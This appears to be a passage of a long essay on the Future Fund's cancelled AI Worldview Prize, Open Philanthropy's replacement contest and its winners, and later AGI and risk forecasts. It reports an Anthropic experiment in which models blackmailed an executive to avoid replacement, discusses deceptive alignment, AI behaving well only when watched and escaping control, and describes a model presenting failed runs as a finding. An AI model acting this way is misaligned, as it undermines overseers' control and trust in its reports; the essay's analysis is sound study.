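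Another commenter argued that refusing to pay people for work they have already done is more unfair than withdrawing a grant from someone about to start a project, and does more damage to future incentives. On this view, the entrants might deserve help before some grantees. The commenter admitted that applying this argument to a prize was "murky", but said that if the prize had led anyone to do extra work, its collapse meant that some people would go unpaid for that work. A funder might honour the promise in part, without paying the full prizes.

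I would not put the entrants ahead of someone like Kettnaker on these grounds.

He had already started his course, given up other plans for it, and been promised a particular sum. The argument works better against grantees who had not yet started. It also does not imply that every entrant should have been paid, because a prize never pays for all the work it prompts. The entrants had lost a chance to win, which a new contest with its own judges would have roughly restored.

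The original rules did little to protect people who were still working on their entries. Jordan Arel had put in a couple of weeks when the Fund collapsed, but he had not submitted anything, so there was no entry to judge. On 13 November he asked how likely a replacement prize was so that he could plan his time. He also suggested that a large funder cover all or part of the prize, which would avoid disrupting people in his position and reward those who had already entered.

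Arel had an answer within ten days, when Open Philanthropy said it would hold its own contest. In a comment on Schukraft's announcement, he called this "fantastic news", but he first asked about the Future Fund's specific and very bold thresholds. Someone who had planned an essay to push a probability past one of those thresholds might have to replan it for different judges.

No one's position in these exchanges depended on the Fund's staff having acted in bad faith. One reader did ask the team about Kerry Vaughan's accusations that Bankman-Fried had behaved unethically years earlier and that effective altruists had covered it up. Vaughan replied that the accusations did not include a claim that members of the Fund had known about fraud while they worked there.

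### The case against Bankman-Fried

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The six guaranteed prizes would have been less than 0.002% of those combined losses.

Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing that the judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. This argument gained some superficial appeal in October 2024, when a bankruptcy court approved a plan to repay customers the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the filing, with interest, though many of them would have been richer if they had kept their cryptocurrency.

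The appeals court rejected the argument on 12 June 2026 and upheld the conviction, as Neumeister reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). The judges found that Bankman-Fried had used FTX as a "personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property, political contributions and investments. That list does not include charity, but he was also the Fund's main donor at the time.

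Prosecutors did not have to prove that Sam Bankman-Fried meant anyone to lose money. In the court's view, he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their deposits to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted by ABC News in *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). By the same reasoning, intending to give the profits away would not have been a defence.

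Bankman-Fried has kept trying to undo the verdict. A judge refused him a new trial, and in the week of the appeal ruling he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to review the case. He wants the justices to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in trials like his, and whether the order to forfeit $11 billion is constitutional, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

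## What became of the entries afterwards?

On 21 November 2022, eleven days after the Future Fund's staff resigned, Open Philanthropy said that it would run its own contest in early 2023. Jason Schukraft, who made the announcement, did not want people's work on their entries to be wasted and expected that they could easily adapt it. But he called the plan "a new contest, not a continuation", with less money, different judges and a different way of choosing winners.

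Schukraft did not say at first whether essays already posted for the Worldview Prize could enter. Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that people with finished essays might hold them back until they knew. On 8 December, Schukraft confirmed that anything first posted since 23 September, when the Future Fund announced its prize, would be eligible. Basil Halperin and Michael Cohen, who both commented under his notice, later won prizes.

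Schukraft and Favaloro published the terms in March 2023 in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* gave the details.

| | Worldview Prize | Open Philanthropy contest |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize | $225,000 in total: two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 |
| Questions | AGI by 2043, AGI by 2100, misalignment risk | AGI by 2043, misalignment risk |
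| Judges | Future Fund staff, with superforecasters as a check | Anonymous employees and contractors of Open Philanthropy |
| Deadline | 23 December 2022 | 31 May 2023 |
| What counted as winning | Moving a probability past a threshold, or writing a canonical reference, a canonical critique or one of the most informative entries | The highest scores, with 67% of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs and 33% for clarifying concepts |
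| Guaranteed awards | At least six, worth $195,000 | All six |

### Which objections did the new rules meet?

The new rules dealt best with the complaint that good essays might go unread. One or two judges would check every submission without knowing who had written it, and all good-faith entries would advance to a second round, where judges would pick at least 24 finalists. Entrants submitted their essays through a form and did not have to post them on a forum, so an unpopular essay had the same chance as a popular one. But an essay had to engage critically with the academic literature to count as good-faith, which may have put off some of the outsiders the Future Fund had hoped to attract.

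Fixed prizes also removed the thresholds that Nuño Sempere had disliked. An essay could win by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution without moving the central estimate, or by identifying a crux that showed what to research next. This was close to what the commenter Pablo had wanted. The contest was formally open for twelve weeks, a week less than the Worldview Prize, but people who had read the November notice had more than six months.

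Oliver Habryka had complained that he did not know Beckstead's cruxes, and the new contest was in one way worse, because Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that nobody would write for one person's beliefs. It did publish the range of their probabilities, about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for misalignment risk. Moving from 5% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1, which is stronger than the Future Fund had required from a pessimist to win $1.5 million. An essay that argued convincingly for a risk of 20% would have raised some judges' estimates and lowered others'.

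The judges still all came from inside Open Philanthropy. David Thorstad again asked for a broader panel. He thought a foundation running a scientific prize would normally appoint at most one or two of its own people and fill the other seats mainly with leading scientists, academics and people from industry. Schukraft answered that he worried about groupthink too, and that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges. But he said it wanted essays that would change its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. A commenter called Larks agreed, arguing that an essay would be no use to Open Philanthropy if it won over an outside judge with arguments Open Philanthropy rejected. Thorstad replied that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may not be the ones that are compelling.

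Larks was right about what a funder can use, but a funder with a blind spot will judge essays with the same blind spot. The Future Fund had tried to guard against this with its superforecasters, and Open Philanthropy did not replace them. Open Philanthropy also kept the narrow scope that Michael Dickens and others had criticised. In December Steven Cuppen asked for a contest that covered people's misuse of AI as well as loss of control, but the final questions did not cover misuse.

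In its contest rules, Open Philanthropy promised to make other arrangements to award the prizes if it ended the contest before choosing winners. The Future Fund's terms had no such clause, though one would not have helped much once FTX was bankrupt.

### Selling a share in an essay

Entrants could also earn money without winning. On 31 March 2023, Austin and Weinberg (2023), in *Manifund x AI Worldviews*, invited authors to sell shares in their possible winnings on Manifund, a funding site. Manifund had no formal link to the contest, but Open Philanthropy had agreed to let authors sell shares. If an author sold 20% of an essay for $1,000 and it then won $25,000, the buyer would get $5,000. Austin and Weinberg thought that earlier contests had paid too little for good work that narrowly missed a prize, and that selling shares would let authors insure themselves. Manifund initially offered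 $50 for 5% of any good-faith entry, which valued the essay at $1,000.

Manifund's *OP AI Worldviews Contest* lists twelve essays, nine of them by people whose work had been on the Worldview Prize lists. Together the twelve raised $760, of which Trevor Klee got $650 and porby got $60. Bates's essay, valued at $1,000, raised nothing, but it was listed under Manifund's own account, so he may never have claimed it. It later won $25,000 in the contest, where prize money averaged $1,667 per submission.

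### One old entry wins

Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions and announced six winners at the end of September 2023. The EA Forum's list of Worldview Prize entries includes only one of the winning essays, which Bates had posted on 18 October 2022. He won a third prize of $25,000, and the opening of his submission still described it as an entry in the Future Fund's contest. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, the FTX Foundation employee who had argued with Bates about averages, had liked the essay but did not expect it to win a prize for changing the Fund's estimates, and the new rules did not require it to bring anyone's estimate below 3%.

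None of the five essays that LessWrong readers had liked best won a prize, though some may not have been submitted. Geoffrey Miller finished the essay he had been drafting when FTX collapsed and posted it on the last day of the new contest. It has 145 points, more than any other essay on EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), but it did not win either. Bates had entered a second essay, on the structure of models of AI risk, but the rules allowed each author only one prize.

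The other third prize went to Michael Cohen, who argued that an AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, however advanced it became. He later expanded the argument with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. Their paper in the journal *AI Magazine*, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), responds to six opposing arguments.

The two second prizes were worth $37,500 each. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is &lt;1% Likely by Default* put the chance that a transformative AI would end up hiding its real goals at below 1%, unless something unusual happened in training. He had reworked earlier posts for the Open Philanthropy contest. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) looked for past events similar enough to the arrival of superhuman AGI to give a starting estimate of the risk. He explained in the comments that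 his own probabilities were still higher than the essay's, though the work had made him think extinction less likely.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) won one of the $50,000 first prizes. Some people fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly jump and the methods that kept it under control stop working. People who expect one often point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in very little evolutionary time. Pope thought this happened for reasons peculiar to evolution. Other animals lose almost everything they learn when they die, but once humans could pass knowledge on to their children, it accumulated very fast. AI training does not discard learning in this way, so Pope did not expect a similar jump.

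### What do interest rates know about AGI?

The other first prize went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for *AGI and the EMH*, published in January 2023. It was the only winner about when AGI would arrive, and it caused the most argument. The essay applied the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), which holds that prices already reflect public information, to real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, and no reason if they expect to be dead by then. Either expectation leads them to save less and borrow more, which pushes rates up. So if investors expected AGI soon, long-term rates should be high, whether they thought AGI would go well or badly.

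The usual formula is r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including for the chance of dying), g is the growth rate, and σ is how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%.

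Chow and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty about when AGI would arrive. They took the 15% chance of catastrophe and the 2043 thresholds from the Worldview Prize, which had been cancelled two months earlier.

| Probability of AGI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

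The last two rows are good evidence that investors did not expect AGI within ten years. The second row is much weaker evidence against Beckstead's 20%, because the model's error is larger than the effect it would have to detect. Even with no AGI, it predicts a rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points too high. The actual rate had also risen by two points during 2022, which the essay attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. The argument was a stronger challenge to Open Philanthropy's judges, because at least one of them put the probability at about 45%.

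It also leaves open whether the investors were right. Chow and colleagues thought they probably were, and that anyone who disagreed should bet on rising rates or borrow cheaply and give the money away. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a later reply, objected that the bet is no use to the person making it, because it ties up her money until she is either dead or too rich to need the winnings. The reply argued that she would do better to spend more now, but that no single person can spend enough to move the interest rate.

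Matthew Barnett, who had entered the contest himself, doubted that there was any link between expectations of AGI and interest rates. He argued that news of AGI might make people more eager to invest, for instance because they hoped to live longer or feared being left behind, and that rates could then fall. Linch Zhang found this more interesting than the other rebuttals. The others argued that investors were wrong about AI, a possibility the essay had allowed for, whereas Barnett argued that rates might not reflect what investors thought.

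### Did the essays change the judges' minds?

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) says that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays. They liked some essays because they argued clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. The announcement adds that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

In the most popular comment, Chris Leong asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its views, since the winners suggested that it was now less worried. Schukraft replied that its staff held many different views, and that even for the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had asked for the best challenges to their thinking, so the winners were naturally more sceptical about the risk than the judges were. Another reader asked whether any essay had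 changed a judge's mind in one of the ways listed in the announcement, but got no answer in the thread.

This could happen even though two thirds of the marks were for changing beliefs, because the marks only ranked the essays, and six had to win even if no judge had changed their mind at all. The smallest shift that would have earned $500,000 from the Future Fund required evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 to 1. If 135 submissions did not change these judges' beliefs much, the Fund would probably not have awarded most of its large prizes, although one judge's beliefs might have changed a lot even if those of the panel as a whole did not.

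Open Philanthropy paid the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, more than any contest winner received, for a report that had not been entered in the contest. The report covered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade each other between June and October 2022. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

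### The complaints

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay when it came out and was confused to see the essay win. He had not thought of entering his rebuttal and now regretted it. His larger complaint was that the caveats did not show readers which arguments the judges had found useful and which they had rejected, so he expected all the authors' and judges' effort to be wasted by default.

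I think this was the most serious criticism. The Future Fund had also refused to explain its decisions, but if it had paid an entrant $1.5 million for moving its estimate of misalignment risk below 3%, everyone would at least have known what it now believed. A $50,000 prize from Open Philanthropy showed only that anonymous judges had rated the essay highly. Open Philanthropy could have fixed much of this by publishing a paragraph on each winner.

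Ted Sanders, whose paper with Ari Allyn-Feuer did not win a prize, was surprised that five of the six winners were about risk. He had assumed that each question would get three prizes, but found no such provision when he reread the rules. If the judges cared more about risk, he would have liked to know beforehand. He defended the interest-rate essay on the grounds that investors lose money when they are wrong, so their opinion is some evidence. He had made a similar argument that AI companies' hiring and market value were far too low for firms that expected to build AGI soon.

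Sanders was also surprised by Bates's prize. At first he thought Bates had got a low number only by averaging differently, but he softened this view after rereading the essay. Jaime Sevilla defended the average and said the real mistake was to treat people's answers to the different stages as independent. He would have worked out each person's overall risk first, then taken the geometric mean of odds.

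Stein-Perlman called Bates's method "doomed" and thought the interest-rate and reference-class essays were very weak evidence even if they were right. He said he would normally have kept this to himself, but he spoke up because Open Philanthropy was so respected that people might put the winners on reading lists without checking them. Another commenter, Muireall, named three essays that deserved more attention than they had received. Two of them, by Marius Hobbhahn and Kiel Brennan-Marquez, had first appeared as Worldview Prize entries.

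The prizes led people to read some of the winners more closely. Mowshowitz set up six prediction markets on whether he would be glad to have reviewed each essay, and used them to choose Pope's. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, he said he was writing because the essay had won first prize. A commenter, Max H, raised a separate objection, that an AI near human level might be able to deceive people after quite a small improvement, so the danger did not depend on a jump like the one in human history. Pope answered that half of his essay was about sudden gains from other causes, which he thought people could manage. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had found his reply useful, and said he would not review the other four essays unless the feedback was unexpectedly good.

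## How do the three probabilities look at the end of 2026?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) closed on 31 October 2022. Over the following winter, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the tournament's participants about AGI, which it described in words close to Beckstead's as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or a transformation just as profound. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reported that the median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and the median AI expert 20%, compared with the 41% implied by Beckstead's trapezoid.

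The institute also asked how likely human extinction would be by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. Superforecasters said 3% and AI experts said 7%, according to Hadshar. The question did not require AI to be the cause, but it excluded futures in which people survive without control, which Beckstead included in his 15%. Even so, anyone who had persuaded Beckstead to adopt the typical superforecaster's answers would have won $500,000 for misalignment risk, and probably another $500,000 for AGI by 2043.

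The answers about dates depended heavily on the wording. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050, and 75% by 2100. When the definition mentioned human labour, they gave only 13% by 2070. The AI experts were no more consistent. They gave 46% on the Bostrom question by 2050 and 20% on the labour definition by 2070, though only five of them answered the Bostrom question.

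Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The superforecasters who did this best put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The lowest forecasts may not deserve the most trust, because superforecasters beat the experts at this only because they were better at predicting one another, and people who often talk to each other might manage that without knowing anything about AI. One participant also said later that their group had barely argued.

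Although these forecasters gave low probabilities, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. Michael Dickens had similarly argued about the prize that a funder's best use of money depends on much more than the size of the risk.

Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record, expected AGI much sooner. In January 2023 it forecast a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A straight line between the first two forecasts gives just over 50% by 2043, which is above the Fund's 45% threshold. However, Samotsvety's definition of AGI only required a system to pass as human in a tough written conversation. A system could meet it without being cheap to run or able to do physical work such as plumbing.

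### What became of the superforecaster panel?

The closest thing to a judgment from the prize's superforecaster panel came out in October 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) presents superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report, collected by Good Judgment, and their answers to three questions about when AGI would arrive and one about catastrophe. The Future Fund started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Carlsmith does not call the project part of the prize, but the two were probably connected, because the Fund had also asked Good Judgment for the prize's panel, and the catastrophe question has the prize's condition, AGI by 2070.

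The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Their median for AGI by 2070 was 40%, almost exactly what Beckstead's trapezoid implies. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, assuming AGI is developed by 2070. This is less than half of Beckstead's 15% and just below the 7% that would have earned an entrant $500,000.

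They also gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

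The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They expected people to build systems that are hard to make safe. Their optimism came from the last three premises, especially the fifth, because they thought people would almost always stop the damage before permanently losing control. Their six probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but they put the overall risk at 1% when they estimated it directly, which illustrates how multiplying many probabilities can give too low an estimate.

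Carlsmith wrote that the reviewers' arguments had not moved him much, but that their numbers, along with those from the tournament and financial markets, had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He reasoned that if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least slightly less worried. He was least inclined to defer on the last premise, because whether a world run by machines counts as a catastrophe is largely an ethical question.

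### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that "Greg says AGI is here", referring to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Anthropic's newest AI model was "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and noted that this leaves out physical work and most actual jobs. Beckstead's standard included both, and AI has not yet changed the world as much as cheap replacements for every worker would.

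If AGI has not arrived, the passage of time alone should have lowered Beckstead's estimate a little. His trapezoid put about 4.3% on the period from the announcement to early December 2026. Subtracting that from the 19.6% for the period up to 2043, and dividing by the 95.7% chance that AGI would not have arrived by now, gives 16%. An entrant who wanted to bring him to 45% today would therefore need evidence that favors AGI by 2043 by 4.3 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 in 2022. But he has also had four years of news about AI, and most of it supports a higher estimate.

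### AGI by 2043 and by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert said 80%. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050.

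Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and a straight line between them gives about 25% by the start of 2043. That is above Beckstead's 20% but well below 45%. The panel's definition was easier than his in one important respect, because it covered only jobs that are mainly non-physical, but harder in that the AI had to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every such job. The AI could cost up to five times as much as the human.

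These experts may be too cautious. The institute also asked them about software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The longest such tasks took a skilled person 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a new measurement put an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours. The experts expected too little progress in software this year, though this doesn't prove that they are wrong about 2043.

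People who work on AI safety give much earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 of those invited to a meeting on existential risk estimated when AGI would arrive, defined as AI able to do more than 90% of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply than people. Half of them gave it at least an even chance of arriving by 2033, and all of them did by 2045. This definition includes physical work and is the closest of the recent ones to Beckstead's. It is also based on what machines could do rather than what employers have adopted, which suits a prize about programs that *can* do any job. But few people who expect AGI in 2090 spend their careers on AI safety, so early dates are to be expected from this group.

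Metaculus has the same problem. Its forecasters' median date for AGI, under its stricter definition, was 2040 in October 2022 and about 2031 by the start of 2025. The 80,000 Hours review *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that these forecasts seem to come from people unusually interested in AI. It also finds the definition too strict because it requires robotics, and too loose because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas.

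| Forecast | AGI by 2043 | Past 45%? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | about 25% | No |
| AI safety meeting, February 2026 | over 50% for most | Yes |
| Metaculus, start of 2025 | over 50% | Yes |

Passing 75% is harder to establish. A forecaster with a median in the early 2030s might well reach it, but her median alone does not show how much probability she assigns to the decades after 2043.

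The expert panel puts the probability of AGI by 2100 at 80%, higher than Beckstead's 60%. No recent group's estimate is close to the 30% that would have won a prize, and the Fund offered no threshold prize for raising this estimate.

### Twenty-seven hours and $25 an hour

Two sets of tests from November 2026 give different impressions of how close AI is to replacing workers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, usually to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on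 tasks with checkable answers and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

Earlier the same week, Epoch AI published results from testing six models on the kind of work its own employees do. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, met 82% of the requirements on average. An earlier round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

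Despite the score of 82%, every one of those pieces of work would have gone back for revision. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a typical failure from the earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent junior researcher would probably have noticed the mistake. However, Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

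The two results are compatible, because METR found a similar weakness when it tested judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

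At Beckstead's $25 an hour, a 27-hour task has a budget of $675. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. If a computer can check the answer, the whole budget is available for running the model, which is plenty. But if a person paid $50 an hour has to spend seven hours checking each attempt, two checks cost $700, which exceeds the budget even before the cost of the AI. Cheap AI therefore replaces a worker only if it is reliable or its mistakes are cheap to find. Programmers can often test whether code runs, but there is no automatic test for whether a research plan is good.

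Neither METR nor Epoch AI tested plumbing or nursing, so AI is further from meeting the full definition of AGI than either result suggests. However, Beckstead thought that automating science and technology would probably be enough, and the evidence for early AGI is stronger in those fields. In another report that month, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop the trend.

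Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen. Even a laboratory that moves twice as fast with AI still needs its scientists. But sixteen years remain until 2043, and Beckstead's 20% now looks too low. Whether the right number is above 45% depends mostly on whether the gains in programming and mathematics will spread to work that is hard to check.

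### The chance of catastrophe

Recent estimates of the risk fall on both sides of Beckstead's 15%. In May and June 2026, the same panel of experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, and 2% if AI progresses slowly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

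The 10% includes disasters that Beckstead excluded, such as a war fought with AI weapons under human control, and disasters from which humanity would recover. It leaves out a loss of control that kills no one, which he included. The experts might therefore be above or below 7% on his question. The 59 people from the safety meeting gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Their question did not take AGI as given, but this makes little difference because most of them expected it within ten years. Adopting either group's median would have changed Beckstead's estimate, but probably not by enough for anyone to win a large prize.

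Experience with real AI systems has not narrowed this range as much as one might expect. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies handled email for a fictional firm, and many of them blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave them few other options. Results like this are evidence that developers do not fully control what their systems try to do, but it is unclear how strong that evidence is.

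How much such behaviour should raise the estimated risk depends on how much more likely it is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. If the chance of seeing it is 90% in the first case and 60% in the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 to 1, which raises a 15% risk to 21%. Raising it to 35% would take a ratio of 3.1 to 1. Three independent incidents at 1.5 to 1 each would be enough, but incidents are rarely independent. If the same training method produced all three, the second and third add much less evidence than the first.

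Another reason is that misbehaving agents bear mainly on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build, which the superforecasters had already put at 58%. Raising it to 100% would only move the product of their six numbers from 0.2% to 0.4%. To change their minds, an incident would have to show that people cannot contain a system that is trying to escape their control. Today's incidents can't show this, because people have contained them. They also give developers a chance to fix the problem, as Carlsmith expected warnings to do. A long period without incidents would be ambiguous too, because the systems could have learned to behave well only while people were watching.

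### What the judges came to think

Beckstead does not appear to have published new figures for any of the three propositions. He has kept working on AI and co-founded the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for laws on the safety of advanced systems. This suggests he still takes the risk seriously, but he would presumably do the same work whether he put the risk at 10% or 40%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's public views changed the most. After working on OpenAI's alignment team, he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a book-length essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued that more computing power, better algorithms and the improvements from turning chatbots into agents would together produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, enough for AI to do the work of an AI researcher. He was optimistic that researchers could solve the technical problem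 of alignment, but feared that a rushed race would leave them too little time. He then started an investment firm based on these views, which is about as close as anyone has come to Beckstead's idea of a credence as a bet.

Avital Balwit, who joined Anthropic, wrote in her 2024 essay *My Last Five Years of Work* that the next three years might be the last in which she had a job. She was thinking of AI that would do nearly all work done at a computer, a narrower standard than the prize's.

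William MacAskill's later work focuses on a different part of the problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They warned about new weapons, dictators whose AI makes them impossible to remove, and the treatment of digital minds, and said that aligned AI would not solve all these problems by itself. In 2022 the Fund thought it might be right about AI but focusing on the wrong part of it. MacAskill now seems to believe something close to that, though an entrant who persuaded him of it could not have won a threshold prize for doing so.

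None of these four organisers appears to have publicly credited a Worldview Prize entry with changing their mind. Aschenbrenner's case rests largely on trends in computing and on what GPT-4 could do. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report had supplied the prior that Beckstead preferred, made a "strong update towards shorter timelines" after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) explained that he learned from the report that AI was already much better at research than he had realised, and was improving faster. He changed his view of whether progress would then speed up without limit only moderately, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

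Carlsmith thought it was partly a mistake to be moved by events in this way. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he described feeling more worried after GPT-4 came out, even though he had long expected such systems. He argued that if people know they will be more frightened once they see powerful AI, they should be more frightened already. An essay can help by making a future event vivid enough to influence readers' beliefs before it happens, as Porby's entry tried to do in September 2022.

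OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three weeks before the Fund's deadline, and GPT-4 the following March. If the Fund had survived, and Beckstead's probability of AGI by 2043 had risen from 20% to 45% while he was reading the entries, he would have had to decide how much of the change came from porby's entry and how much from OpenAI's releases.
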